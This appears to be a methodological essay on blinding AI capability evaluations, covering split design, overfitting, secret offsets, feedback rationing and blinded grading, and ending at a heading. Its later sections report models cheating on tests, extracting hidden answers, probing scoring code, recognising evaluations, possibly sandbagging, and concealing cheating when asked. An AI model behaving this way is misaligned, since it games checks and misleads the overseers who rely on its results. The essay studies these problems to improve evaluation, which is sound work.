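Blinding doesn't help if the threshold is in the wrong place. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) argues that a threshold must correspond closely to the threat it is supposed to detect. METR expects more uncertainty about whether a threshold is in the right place than about which side of it a model falls on. If a model that solves 35% of the tasks can help with a serious attack, an unbiased score of 47% against a threshold of 50% will still give false reassurance.

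Weak tasks cause a similar problem. METR acknowledges that its tasks, however carefully evaluators ran them, would miss a model that was extraordinarily persuasive but not very good with computers.

A small budget also produces a low score without any bias. METR's protocol allows at least twice as much spending on computing as a human would cost for the same task, and METR concedes that success at a much higher price could still be concerning. A blinded team with too few tokens may accurately measure only what the model can do within that limit. Blinding also doesn't make a reluctant developer try harder. METR points out that a developer who wants a low score can get one through poor elicitation, without knowing the test tasks.

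Finally, developers may replace the test after unblinding. METR suggests that a developer whose model reaches a threshold of concern should often pause and build a more thorough test, since the original is only an early warning. But it warns that developers could come under intense pressure to design the new test to give the result they want. Blinding the first test would not prevent this, because everyone involved would already know the old score.

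## Does tuning on separate tasks keep the deciding score hidden?

The simplest way to blind an elicitation team is to use the development and held-out splits that careful testers already have. The team tunes on the development split, then freezes the setup. The results custodian runs the held-out tasks once and compares the score with the threshold. Nobody on the team sees a held-out result before the freeze, so the team won't fix the six attempts with cut-off instructions unless the same bug also shows up on the development tasks.

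NAAIMES, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends much the same for automated question-and-answer tests. It suggests using two to five items for first experiments, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, and it tells evaluators not to look at the final set while tuning. This split is meant to make the score accurate. Whether it also keeps the score secret depends on how well the team can predict that score.

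### Predicting the hidden score

In the invented example, the 60 development tasks and the 100 held-out tasks come at random from one pool. Suppose the model would solve a proportion p of all tasks of this kind. Its score on n tasks varies around p by chance, with variance p(1−p)/n. The errors on the two splits are independent, so their variances add, and the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of

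√( p(1−p) × (1/n_dev + 1/n_held) )

The team doesn't know p, but it can use the development score as an estimate. If that score is 70%, the standard deviation is √(0.7 × 0.3 × (1/60 + 1/100)), or about 7.5 percentage points. The 50% threshold is 20 points, or 2.7 standard deviations, below the development score. The held-out score therefore has about a 99.6% chance of reaching the threshold, so the team can be almost certain of the verdict before the custodian runs the held-out tasks.

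If the development score is 53%, the standard deviation is about 8.2 points and the probability is only 64%.

| Development score | Chance that the held-out score reaches 50% |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.4% |
| 40% | 11% |
| 47% | 36% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 53% | 64% |
| 60% | 89% |
| 70% | 99.6% |

(These figures treat the score as continuous instead of counting whole tasks.)

After tuning on separate tasks, the team can still guess some results, but its guesses are least reliable when its choices could change the verdict. In the earlier examples, uneven checking and selective exclusions moved the score by about two or three points. That is too little to change the verdict on a model heading for 70%, so it does little harm if the team can guess that result. A shift of that size could change the verdict on a model near 50%, but there the team's guess is little better than chance.

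Adding tasks to both splits weakens blinding because the development score becomes a better predictor of the held-out score. With ten times as many tasks in both, a development score of 53% would give an 88% chance of reaching the threshold. Enlarging only the development split weakens blinding less. With 600 development tasks and 100 held-out ones, the chance is 71%, because the team can't predict how luck will affect the score on those 100 tasks, however well it knows the model. This is convenient, since teams need many development tasks to tell whether a change has helped.

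Shrinking the held-out split is a poor way to hide the deciding score. If the developer used 120 of the 160 tasks for tuning and 40 for the deciding score, roughly as NAAIMES suggests, a development score of 53% would still give a 63% chance, and the standard error of the deciding score would rise from 5 points to about 8.

### What else the team knows

The formula assumes that the developer assigned tasks to the splits at random and that success on one task is independent of success on another. Real pools often contain families of related tasks. If each family goes entirely into one split, the two scores can differ by more than the formula implies, which makes the blind stronger. The formula also assumes one attempt per task. Averaging several attempts removes some of the luck and makes the held-out score easier to predict.

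It also treats the tasks as a sample from a larger population. In its report AI 800-3, NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's questions from "generalized accuracy" across the larger population. A development score is evidence about generalized accuracy, so the team can use it to predict the score on any other sample from the same population.

The assumption that the team knows only the development score is more doubtful. The team has probably tested earlier models, and the custodian will have revealed their held-out scores. If the held-out tasks were several points harder than the development tasks for the last two models, the team will expect the same for this one. It may also have a view of how fast models are improving. Suppose past progress suggests that the new model should solve about 60% of such tasks, give or take 8 points. Combining that with a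 development score of 53% puts the best estimate near 56% and raises the chance of reaching the threshold from 64% to about 79%.

METR also asks evaluators to check their whole procedure on a reference model whose abilities they already know. If the elicitation team sees that model's score on the held-out tasks, it learns how hard those tasks are. The custodian could do this check alone and report only whether the procedure seems sound. Writing new held-out tasks for every model would solve more of the problem, but good tasks are expensive.

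### Choosing the best of many setups

The formula also assumes that tuning hasn't inflated the development score, but it usually has. Suppose a team tries 20 setups on its 60 development tasks and keeps the one with the highest score, when in fact all 20 would solve 45% of such tasks. Each score has a standard error of about 6.4 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen setup scores about 57%, which is 12 points too high. Its expected score on the held-out tasks is still 45%, because the team didn't use those tasks to choose it.

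Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it can occur even if the model learns nothing from the tasks. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that researchers should separate the data when choosing a prompt so that the choice itself does not bias the estimate.

Twelve points is a high estimate because the 20 setups all attempt the same tasks. An easy draw of tasks raises all their scores together without widening the winner's lead. If the errors of any two setups have a correlation of 0.5, the average inflation falls to about 8.5 points.

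Hu and Tang (2026) measured the effect in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, using small Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions. In each of 20 rounds, a model proposed four rewrites, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of items. Hu and Tang then scored the results on 600 other items. In the later rounds, tuning had inflated the score by about 14 points with a small set of 16 items, 7 points with 64, and 2 points with 256. The middle case is close to the 60 tasks in the example. The tests were simple, such as sorting bank customers' questions and solving school maths problems. Hu and Tang expect more inflation, other things being equal, when chance also changes the results from one attempt to the next, as it does with agents.

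The gap between reported and true gains can be much larger than the true gain itself. Hu and Tang also ran GEPA, an existing program for improving prompts, starting from instructions that were already good. When it chose between prompts using 16 items, the reported gains were 25 points on each of two tasks, but the true gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

Inflation makes the held-out score harder to guess, but it isn't a reliable way to hide it. A team that doesn't correct its 57% development score for inflation would estimate about an 80% chance of reaching 50% on the held-out tasks, when the true chance is below 20%. However, a team that knows how many setups it tried can subtract a rough correction. It can also set aside some development tasks and score the chosen setup on those. Hu and Tang found that 64 unused items removed the average bias from the reported gain and cut its typical error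 from 15.5 points to 5.7. Setting tasks aside is good practice for other reasons, and it still leaves the team unsure whether a model near the threshold will reach it.

Stopping early has a limited effect for the same reason. If a team quits after two of four planned rounds because it wants a low result, it lowers the held-out score only by the real improvement the last two rounds would have brought. Lucky gains in the development score would not have carried over. The real improvement is still lost, so the design still needs a stopping rule.

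When several setups are nearly tied, the team could leave the choice to the custodian. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose freezing a shortlist and then repeatedly dividing a separate pool of items into two parts. One part determines each setup's weight, and the other supplies the scores. They tried this with 11 open models on law and maths questions. Simply reporting the best score on the shortlist gave results averaging 1 to 3 points above their reference value.

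Their version would need changing to test for a dangerous ability, because an attacker would use the best setup, and the settings in their main experiments give a result close to a plain average of the shortlist. With those settings, a setup that scores ten points higher than another gets only about 11% more weight.

### Harder held-out tasks

The custodian could try to stop the team from inferring the held-out score from the development score by making the held-out tasks harder. A development score of 70% might then correspond to 55% or 35% on the held-out tasks, and a team that has never seen results from the harder tasks couldn't tell which.

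The transcripts might still reveal the deciding score. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs and other institutes, examined how much a model's work on easy tasks reveals about its ability on harder ones. For each half-year, the researchers classed tasks as easy if the three best models from the previous half-year had all solved them, and as hard otherwise. They then tried to predict how well 16 newer models would do on the hard tasks, using only transcripts of easy tasks that those models had solved. Because every transcript showed a success, the predictions had to be based on how the models had approached the tasks.

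The best method had a language model compare transcripts in pairs, one from the new model and one from a reference model. Its mean squared error was 0.26 on the study's scale of ability, against 1.37 for assuming that each new model was as good as the average reference model. Those figures correspond to typical errors of about 0.5 and 1.2 units. In the simplest statistical model of this type, half a unit is the difference between solving a task 50% and 62% of the time. Overall, scoring transcripts one at a time, or using features such as their length, was not significantly better than assuming average ability.

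The comparisons worked well on hacking tasks, where their error was 0.26, against 1.39 for the simple assumption. Removing either the model's reasoning or its tool use from these transcripts increased the error almost fourfold. The method also beat the simple assumption for all six closed models tested on coding tasks, even with the reasoning hidden.

The method failed badly in early 2025, when the first reasoning models appeared. Unlike the reference models, these models work through a problem at length before they answer. The comparisons underestimated the reasoning models' ability in mathematics by 2 to 3 units, and deleting the reasoning from the transcripts removed only about half of the squared error. In mathematics and science, the method did no better than the simple assumption in four of the ten periods tested.

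A harder held-out split hides the deciding score somewhat better than a split from the same pool, but not much. Predictions of the score have an error of 12 points near the threshold, compared with about 8 in the original design. These predictions also depend on knowing how the reference models did on the hard tasks. If the custodian kept those results secret too, a team could judge that the new model was better than the last one without knowing where either stood relative to the threshold. The score would be best hidden for a model that works in an unfamiliar way.

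Harder tasks also make it more likely that the team misses a problem. Long tasks may exceed a memory limit that short ones never reach, and the team would have had no reason to fix it.

### Held-out tasks of a different kind

A developer could go further and tune on one kind of task, such as finding flaws in source code, while holding out another, such as moving through a company's network. The development score would then be a much weaker guide to the held-out score, but the tuning may also improve performance on the held-out task much less. AISI describes current elicitation methods as "often inconsistent and poorly transferable across models and tasks".

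*Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) shows how tuning on separate tasks can go wrong. The researchers had Claude Opus 5 improve the software around a weaker model, GPT-OSS-20B, on three classification tasks: diagnosing diseases from symptoms, naming the charges in criminal cases, and working out the ingredients of chemical reactions. They then tested the new software on financial records, emotions in short texts, and bank customers' questions. When the model had 64 attempts at each question, the share it solved was 6, 8 and 11 percentage points lower, respectively, than with the original software. With a single attempt, it had done slightly better on the financial records and emotions, but that lead was gone by the second attempt. The drop over many attempts matters because an attacker who can check whether an attempt worked may well make many.

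Part of the cause was visible in the code. A criminal case can involve several charges, so the tuned software's template allowed several labels in one answer. The software used the same template for the bank customers' questions, and the model gave two labels where only one could be correct.

Tests of secure programming show similar losses. *Harmony Harness* (2026) reports that software tuned on one benchmark with an existing method scored lower on a second benchmark than untuned software did, 39.3 against 42.9. With the benchmarks swapped, the scores were 36.7 and 46.7. A new method, which separated general improvements from benchmark-specific fixes and carried over only the general ones, produced gains of 14 and 23 points.

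Tuning can also fail to carry over within a single benchmark. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had models improve their agent software on 45 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. The researchers picked the best version using 10 more tasks and tested it on another 34. Across three models, the average score was 63.2% both before and after tuning. Wang and colleagues suggest that a command line and a basic prompt are already enough for most tasks these models can solve, which would leave little for tuning to add.

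Other results are more encouraging. *HarnessCompass* (2026) describes agent software, tuned with GPT-5.4, that raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on unseen tasks from 70.2% to 73.6%. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) proposes tuning on five benchmarks at once, so that each change has to work for several kinds of task. Transfer seems to depend heavily on the method and on how varied the development tasks are.

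In a capability test, failure to transfer is dangerous because it lowers the score. Suppose tuning on similar tasks would raise a model's score from 45% to 55%, but tuning on a different kind of task adds nothing. The held-out score would be about 45%, and the developer would not apply the safeguards. An attacker would tune on the attack itself and reach 55%. This ten-point error is more than three times the one caused by uneven checking in the earlier example, so tuning on separate tasks would introduce a larger bias than it prevented.

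The development split would be safer if it contained some tasks of every kind in the held-out split, although this makes the held-out score easier to predict. Another option is to let the model adapt during the sealed run. On the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, Wang and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite its own software while it worked on each game, and its average score rose from 43.3 to 77.5. This approach requires tasks that give the model useful feedback as it works. The team could also receive limited feedback from the held-out split, but this would leak some information about the held-out results.

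### Secret weights

The custodian could keep the tasks the same and hide how much each one counts. There appear to be no published trials of this in capability testing, but its effect is easy to calculate. Suppose half of the 100 held-out tasks, chosen at random, count three times as much as the others, and only the custodian knows which.

The weights change almost nothing for a team that has seen no held-out results, and a development score of 53% still gives about a 64% chance of reaching the threshold. They hide more from somebody who has read the transcripts. Someone who counts 47 successes would know the weighted score only to within about 5 points either way, and would put the chance that it reaches 50% at roughly 12%. They also couldn't tell how much repairing a particular task would matter. The drawback is that the weighted score is as noisy as a score from 80 equally weighted tasks.

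Weights based on task difficulty hide the deciding score better. If a model solves 80% of the easier half of the tasks and 26% of the harder half, its unweighted score is 53%. Tripling the weight of the harder half gives 39.5%, and tripling the weight of the easier half gives 66.5%. But such weights decide the verdict, so whoever sets them has as much power as whoever sets the threshold. The weights would need to be justified by the threat and fixed before testing begins, and a team of hacking experts could probably guess a well-justified set.

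Solving another task can only raise the score, whatever the weights are. So a team that hopes for a low score still knows which repairs would raise it, even if it doesn't know by how much.

### A threshold that the team does not know

The developer could instead let the team see scores but hide the cut-off score that triggers the safeguards. Developers publish their thresholds, but often in words rather than as scores, so the exact cut-off could stay secret. If the team believes the cut-off is equally likely to be anywhere between 40% and 60%, they would give a model that scores 53% a 65% chance of being above it. They would still be confident that a model scoring more than 60% had crossed the cut-off.

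This avoids the problem of transfer, because the team can tune on tasks like the ones that count. But it is weaker in another way, because the team can watch the actual score move and will know that a lower score is safer for the release. The team can still exclude tasks or repeat runs in ways that lower the score, though it won't know when the score is low enough.

A secret cut-off also interferes with planning, because the people who prepare the safeguards need to know how close a model is to it. Outsiders will want proof that nobody moved the cut-off after seeing the score. The custodian would also have to apply the stopping rule, since the rule depends on the distance to the cut-off. The team could then infer something about where the cut-off lies from an order to continue.

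The cut-off also becomes easier to infer as the team tests more models. If one model triggers the safeguards with a score of 55% and the next avoids them with 47%, the team knows the cut-off lies between those scores. After a few more models score near the threshold, the team will know the number almost exactly. The developer can prevent this by changing the tasks or the cut-off, but that makes results harder to compare across models.

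## Could evaluators learn that a score rose without learning how high it is?

When the development tasks differ from the held-out ones, a team may need some feedback from the held-out tasks to tune well, but it doesn't need the total scores. To choose between two setups, it needs to know which did better and by roughly how much. A five-point gain is equally useful to know about whether the score rises from 27% to 32% or from 47% to 52%, although only the second gain crosses the threshold. So the results custodian could run each setup on the held-out tasks and reveal only the differences between their scores.

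### Adding a secret offset

The secret offset that particle physicists use can hide how high a score is while still showing that it rose. In the invented example, the custodian draws one number at random between −20 and +20, adds it to every held-out total for this model, and reveals it after the freeze. If the number is +11 and the true score rises from 47% to 52%, the team sees 58% and then 63%. It learns that the new setup solved five more tasks, but not that the model has crossed the 50% threshold.

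The offset adds no noise to the comparison, and near the threshold the displayed score reveals little about whether the true score reaches it. A displayed 58% could correspond to any true score from 38% to 78%. A team with a development score of 53% already estimates about a 64% chance of reaching 50%, and seeing the 58% raises that estimate only to about 67%.

A displayed score above 70% or below 30% reveals which side of the threshold the true score is on. For example, a displayed 75% means that the true score is at least 55%. A true score of 52% has a 5% chance of producing such a revealing display, and a true score of 60% has a 25% chance. A wider range of offsets would hide more without making the comparisons any worse. With offsets between −100 and +100, the chance for a true score of 52% would fall to 1%, though some displayed scores would be negative or above 100%.

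Anyone who sees which tasks the model solved in one run can work out the offset. They can count 47 successes, subtract that from the displayed 58, and then calculate the true score behind every other total for this model. The team could also find the offset without seeing per-task results, by submitting a setup whose true score it knows. For example, an agent that does nothing scores 0%, so the custodian would display 11%. A server fault that made every attempt fail would reveal the offset by accident. The custodian therefore has to withhold totals from such runs and use a separate offset for any reference model whose score the team knows.

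Mathematically, a secret offset works like a secret cut-off, since the team doesn't know which number on its shifted scale matches the threshold. But with an offset, the real threshold can stay public, and the custodian can draw a new offset for each model so that earlier verdicts don't help the team locate the threshold on the new scale.

The two methods also share a weakness because the team still knows that a lower score is safer for the release. By contrast, when a physicist hopes to match an earlier measurement, a secret offset hides whether raising or lowering the result would bring it closer.

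A secret offset doesn't prevent the winner's curse either, because the offset cancels out when the team compares setups on the held-out tasks. To limit the winner's curse, the custodian has to ration the feedback.

### Rationing the feedback

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a "reusable holdout", a way to consult the same held-out data many times without overfitting to it. Their main algorithm, Thresholdout, would work roughly like this in a capability test:

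1. The custodian chooses a tolerance, such as 5 points, a noise level, and a budget.
2. The team submits a setup, and the custodian compares its development score with its held-out score.
3. If the gap is smaller than the tolerance, which the custodian blurs with a little random noise, the custodian simply repeats the development score.
4. If the gap is larger, the custodian reports the held-out score with noise added and takes one unit from the budget.
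5. When the budget runs out, the custodian stops answering.

As long as the team's tuning carries over to the held-out tasks, the team learns very little about those tasks and can keep asking for scores. But because Thresholdout keeps the reported score accurate, the team still learns roughly how high the score is. If the development score is 57% and the custodian repeats it, the held-out score is probably between 52% and 62%, above the threshold. If the held-out score is 47%, the custodian reports a number close to 47%.

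A companion algorithm, SparseValidate, suits blinding better. The custodian answers yes-or-no questions about the held-out data and limits both the number of questions and the number of yes answers. Dwork and colleagues give the example of asking whether accuracy reaches a certain value, which here would reveal the verdict. The custodian could instead accept only comparisons, such as whether a new setup solved at least five more tasks than the best one so far.

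Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a simpler algorithm for the public leaderboards of machine-learning competitions:

1. The custodian chooses a step, such as 5 points.
2. The team submits a setup, and the custodian scores it on the held-out tasks.
3. If the score beats the current record by more than one step, the custodian rounds it to the nearest step and announces it as the new record.
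4. Otherwise the custodian repeats the old record.

The team therefore never learns of small gains, which are often due to chance. The table shows what a team would see over four rounds of elicitation under each arrangement.

| Round | True score | With an offset of +11 | Ladder with a 5-point step | "At least 5 points better than the best accepted setup?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 55% | 45% | (first setup) |
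| 2 | 48% | 59% | 45% | No |
| 3 | 51% | 62% | 50% | Yes |
| 4 | 53% | 64% | 50% | No |

The Ladder releases the approximate best score so far, so unmodified it would let the team see when the model reached the threshold. To prevent this, the custodian could add a secret offset to the released scores, or announce only that the best score has risen.

Blum and Hardt also describe a version without a fixed step. The custodian announces a gain only if it exceeds its standard error, which depends on how many individual results changed. Suppose a new setup solves 10 tasks that the old one failed and fails 5 that the old one solved. The net gain is 5 points, with a standard error of about 3.8, so the custodian announces it. If the counts are instead 20 and 15, the net gain is the same but the standard error is about 5.9, so the custodian reports no change.

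To test this version, Blum and Hardt attacked it by submitting random guesses at 4,000 hidden labels and combining the ones that happened to score well. On an ordinary leaderboard, the combination looked much better than chance, although it was useless on other data. The Ladder's scores showed only a small bias. On 1,785 real submissions to a competition, the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard.

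In *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions*, Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) found an attack that defeats the Ladder when the dataset is small. They simulated 120 cases, each with 1,000 measurements unrelated to the outcome, and used about a third of the cases to compute the leaderboard scores. They then built a prediction by repeatedly adding whichever measurement had most recently set a new best score. After ten rounds, the leaderboard showed an error of about 0.4, but the true error was about 1, no better than always guessing the average.

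An honest elicitation team wouldn't do this on purpose, but a program that automatically rewrites agent software to beat the last record might do something similar. Chaibub Neto and colleagues suggest announcing the average score over random resamples of the data instead of the actual score, which makes small lucky gains harder to exploit.

### How much bias can a few answers cause?

The mathematical guarantees behind these algorithms are weak for a test of 100 tasks. With ten submissions and a 5-point step, Blum and Hardt's theorem guarantees with 95% confidence only that the announced record is within about 92 points of the truth. The theorem by Dwork and colleagues requires about a million held-out tasks to guarantee, at the same confidence, that Thresholdout keeps ten answers within 10 points with a budget of one. The algorithms probably do much better in practice, because the constants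 in such proofs are usually very cautious, but nobody could cite these theorems to defend a verdict based on 100 tasks.

According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), halving the Ladder's error takes about eight times as many tasks, because the number needed grows with the cube of the precision. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) presents a randomised version that reduces this factor to a little under six.

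Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, derived a limit that applies to any way of choosing a setup. Let I be the amount of information that the choice contains about the luck in the held-out results, measured in nats. A yes-or-no answer carries at most ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If the score is an average over n independent tasks, each either solved or failed, then the average bias is at most

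√( I / (2n) )

Ten yes-or-no answers carry at most 6.9 nats, so they could bias the score by up to √(6.9/200), or about 19 points, on 100 tasks and by up to 6 points on 1,000. A single answer could bias a 100-task score by up to 6 points. Exact totals allow more bias. A total out of 100 has 101 possible values, so it carries up to 4.6 nats, and ten totals could bias the score by up to 48 points. Adding a secret offset to every total doesn't reduce this, because the team still sees the exact differences between totals.

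The real bias can be much smaller than the limit or fairly close to it. If the team picks the best of 20 equally good setups, I is ln 20, or 3.0 nats, and the formula gives a limit of 12 points. If the setups' errors are independent, the actual average inflation is about 9 points. Russo and Zou show that the bias shrinks when one option is much better than the others, because luck then has little influence on the choice.

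Another drawback is that the formula limits only the average bias over many tests. *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) notes that such limits don't provide high-probability guarantees, which a developer would want for a decision about one model.

The custodian can reduce I by adding fresh noise to each answer. Without noise, the error after k answers can grow with the square root of k. In Russo and Zou's scheme, it grows with the fourth root, so after 16 answers it has grown by a factor of two instead of up to four. But with 100 tasks, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 5 points for the first answer and 9 for the tenth, so the team could not reliably detect a true gain of 5 points.

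With a small test, the custodian can therefore give only a few coarse answers. The custodian could instead use 50 of the held-out tasks for feedback and keep the other 50 for the deciding score. The team could then overfit only to the feedback tasks, but the standard error of the deciding score would rise from 5 to about 7 points.

### How much do people overfit in practice?

Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, divides its test data in this way. Entrants see their score on a public split each time they submit. Their scores on a private split stay hidden until the competition ends, and these decide the winner. The gap between an entry's two scores shows roughly how much its makers overfitted to the public split.

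In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues studied 120 of these competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. The public and private scores generally agreed well. Even among the highest-scoring entries, overfitting typically inflated accuracy by less than 1 percentage point. Blum and Hardt offer a possible explanation. If people use held-out scores only to check whether a new attempt clearly beats their previous best, they are in effect following the Ladder.

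This is better than the theory suggests, but most of the competitions had far more test items than a capability test has tasks. Among the four most popular competitions that Roelofs and colleagues examined in detail, the smallest public split had 3,171 items. One of the few competitions with a large gap had a public split of just 90 items, close to the 100 tasks in the example. Another with a large gap had about 4,000 items, but they came from only seven people, much as a large set of hacking tasks might come from a few task families. Hu and Tang also found inflation of several points in experiments with small sets of items.

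Large competitions have exceptions too. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) finds that public and private scores usually move in parallel but can vary considerably. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Higgs boson contest with almost 2,000 participants in which the team that led the public ranking came eighth in the private one. That team had been adjusting its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score.

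Kaggle's entrants also had different incentives from an elicitation team's. They wanted high scores and could lose the prize by overfitting. An elicitation team that hopes for a low score might use the same feedback to decide when to stop improving the model, and the Kaggle data cannot show how often that would happen.

### Hiding which model gave the answer

Some capability tests depend on human judgement, such as when experts rate a model's advice on a laboratory procedure. The custodian can hide from graders which answers are the model's by removing names, giving all answers the same format, and mixing in answers from older models and perhaps human experts.

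If the graders only compare answers in pairs, their verdicts show which model did better, but not how good either was. To reach a decision, the custodian could include reference answers that just meet the threshold and reveal after the freeze how the new model compared with them.

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used paired comparisons of this kind. For it, 149 physicians compared answers from Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and OpenEvidence, a specialised medical tool. Each physician saw two answers at a time, in random order and identical formatting, and did not know which systems were in the study. The researchers planned the statistics in advance and hid the systems' identities during the analysis. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 24.7 percentage points.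 OpenEvidence ran the survey, though the researchers had agreed on the method and were not affiliated with the company.

The physicians may still have recognised some of the systems. A system can be identified by the sources it tends to cite, so the main analysis used answers without citations. Length was another clue, since GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons. About half of the physicians had OpenEvidence accounts and may have known its style. OpenEvidence also came out ahead among those without accounts, but by less. The difference could mean that account holders recognised it, or that they prefer the kind of answer it gives.

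In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to interview psychiatric patients and compared it with the original model. They call the study double-blind, meaning neither the 32 psychiatrists who played the patients nor the 15 others who scored the transcripts knew which version had conducted an interview. Each of the 32 played the same patient with both versions, in random order and at least 48 hours apart. The trained version received the higher score in 46 of 60 pairs of interviews.

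But the trained version took a median of 60 turns per interview and the original took 8. The actors almost certainly noticed this, and Schmidgall and colleagues acknowledge that it may have given the actors a clue. The scorers were probably better blinded, because they did not see the two interviews side by side. Their preference for the trained version was also not significantly correlated with the difference in length, although the estimate (0.18, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.43) is consistent with a moderate correlation.

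A frontier model may be even easier to recognise. If it solves a problem that every older model fails, evaluators could guess from the correct answer alone which model wrote it. Mixing in answers from human experts would make that guess less certain. The custodian could also standardise the length and style of the answers, but rewriting them might remove a detail that makes them dangerous or introduce an error.

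Removing names may not be enough for automated graders either. When Feng and colleagues had language models judge the same unlabelled answers, GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own, especially on accuracy. A developer that grades the test with its new model, or a close relative, could get a biased score.

Once all the marks are in, the custodian can check how well the mask worked by asking the graders to guess which model wrote each answer. If four models wrote equal numbers of answers, random guesses would be right about 25 times in 100. If the graders were right 40 times in 100, they could recognise some of the models, and the custodian should treat their marks as only partly blinded.

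## Who can read the transcripts without learning the result?

A custodian can withhold the held-out total, shift it by a secret number, or release it in small pieces. But the total means little until someone has read the runs (individual attempts at a task) behind it, because factors other than the model's ability can determine how a run ends. Anyone who reads enough runs to find those factors also learns how often the model succeeded.

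### What a raw score can hide

Sometimes the test is broken. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the institute once accidentally set up a hacking task that no model could solve, so failing it isn't evidence about a model's ability.

Time limits can mislead evaluators. On Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points lower than the older GPT-5 Codex with the same agent software. Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) concludes that time-outs probably caused the drop. When Transluce, which makes a tool for analysing transcripts, repeated the test, the newer model's time-out rate was 49% and the older one's was 29%. The prompt had not mentioned a time limit. On tasks where neither model timed out, the newer one scored 7 points higher. The original gap is therefore a poor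 guide to ability, although this comparison leaves out the slowest tasks and so doesn't prove that the newer model is better overall.

Besides refusing a task, a model may do half of it and suggest that someone else finish it. METR counts that as a spurious failure too.

Someone also has to read the transcripts of successful runs, because the model may have memorised the answer. METR wants specific evidence of memorisation before evaluators exclude a high-scoring task. The evidence could be long word-for-word quotations from a known solution, or a complete working answer written without the trial and error the task normally takes.

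Or the model may have cheated. AISI found that every model it checked for cheating tried it at least some of the time. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the task, or probed the evaluation software for the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs.

A model that recognises the test and holds back is the hardest thing to spot, because a run it fails on purpose can look like an ordinary failure. METR (2026) observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. In April, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sealed test environments had worked out the institute's name. METR's guidelines suggest trying the whole evaluation procedure on a "password-locked" model, one trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, to see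 whether the evaluators notice.

When AISI asked models about their own cheating, they did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They also often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes.

### One set of runs, three scores

Even after someone has found the invalid runs, the score depends on how evaluators count them. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 is an extreme case. The headline measure, the model's time horizon, is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR estimates it by fitting a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the expert's time.

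GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same type of agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In others it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the scoring tests contained. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
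|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. This is partly because METR's tasks take people at most about a day, so the two higher figures are extrapolations. METR regards anything above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. Excluding the runs with cheating also removed all data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

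METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, relying instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

The same problem can change the verdict in the invented example. Suppose the model solves 55 of the 100 held-out tasks but exploits a flaw in the scoring on 10 of those 55. If those 10 count as successes, the score is 55%. If they count as failures, it is 45%, which is below the threshold. If the custodian drops them, the score is 45 out of 90, or exactly 50%, which meets the threshold.

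A model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the task, so METR's rule is sensible for measuring what a model has demonstrated. But the model might have been able to solve the task honestly, and for a dangerous ability, scoring it too low is the worse mistake. On a hacking test, breaking into the scoring software may itself be evidence of skill. Dropping the runs in which the model cheated assumes that it would have done about as well on those tasks as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly on the hard ones.

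Closing the flaw and running the task again is usually best, though the model may find another flaw. The developer should write down its rule, whatever it is, before the first held-out run, because anyone who knows the figures 55, 45 and 50 can see which rule lets the release go ahead.

### Someone has to watch live

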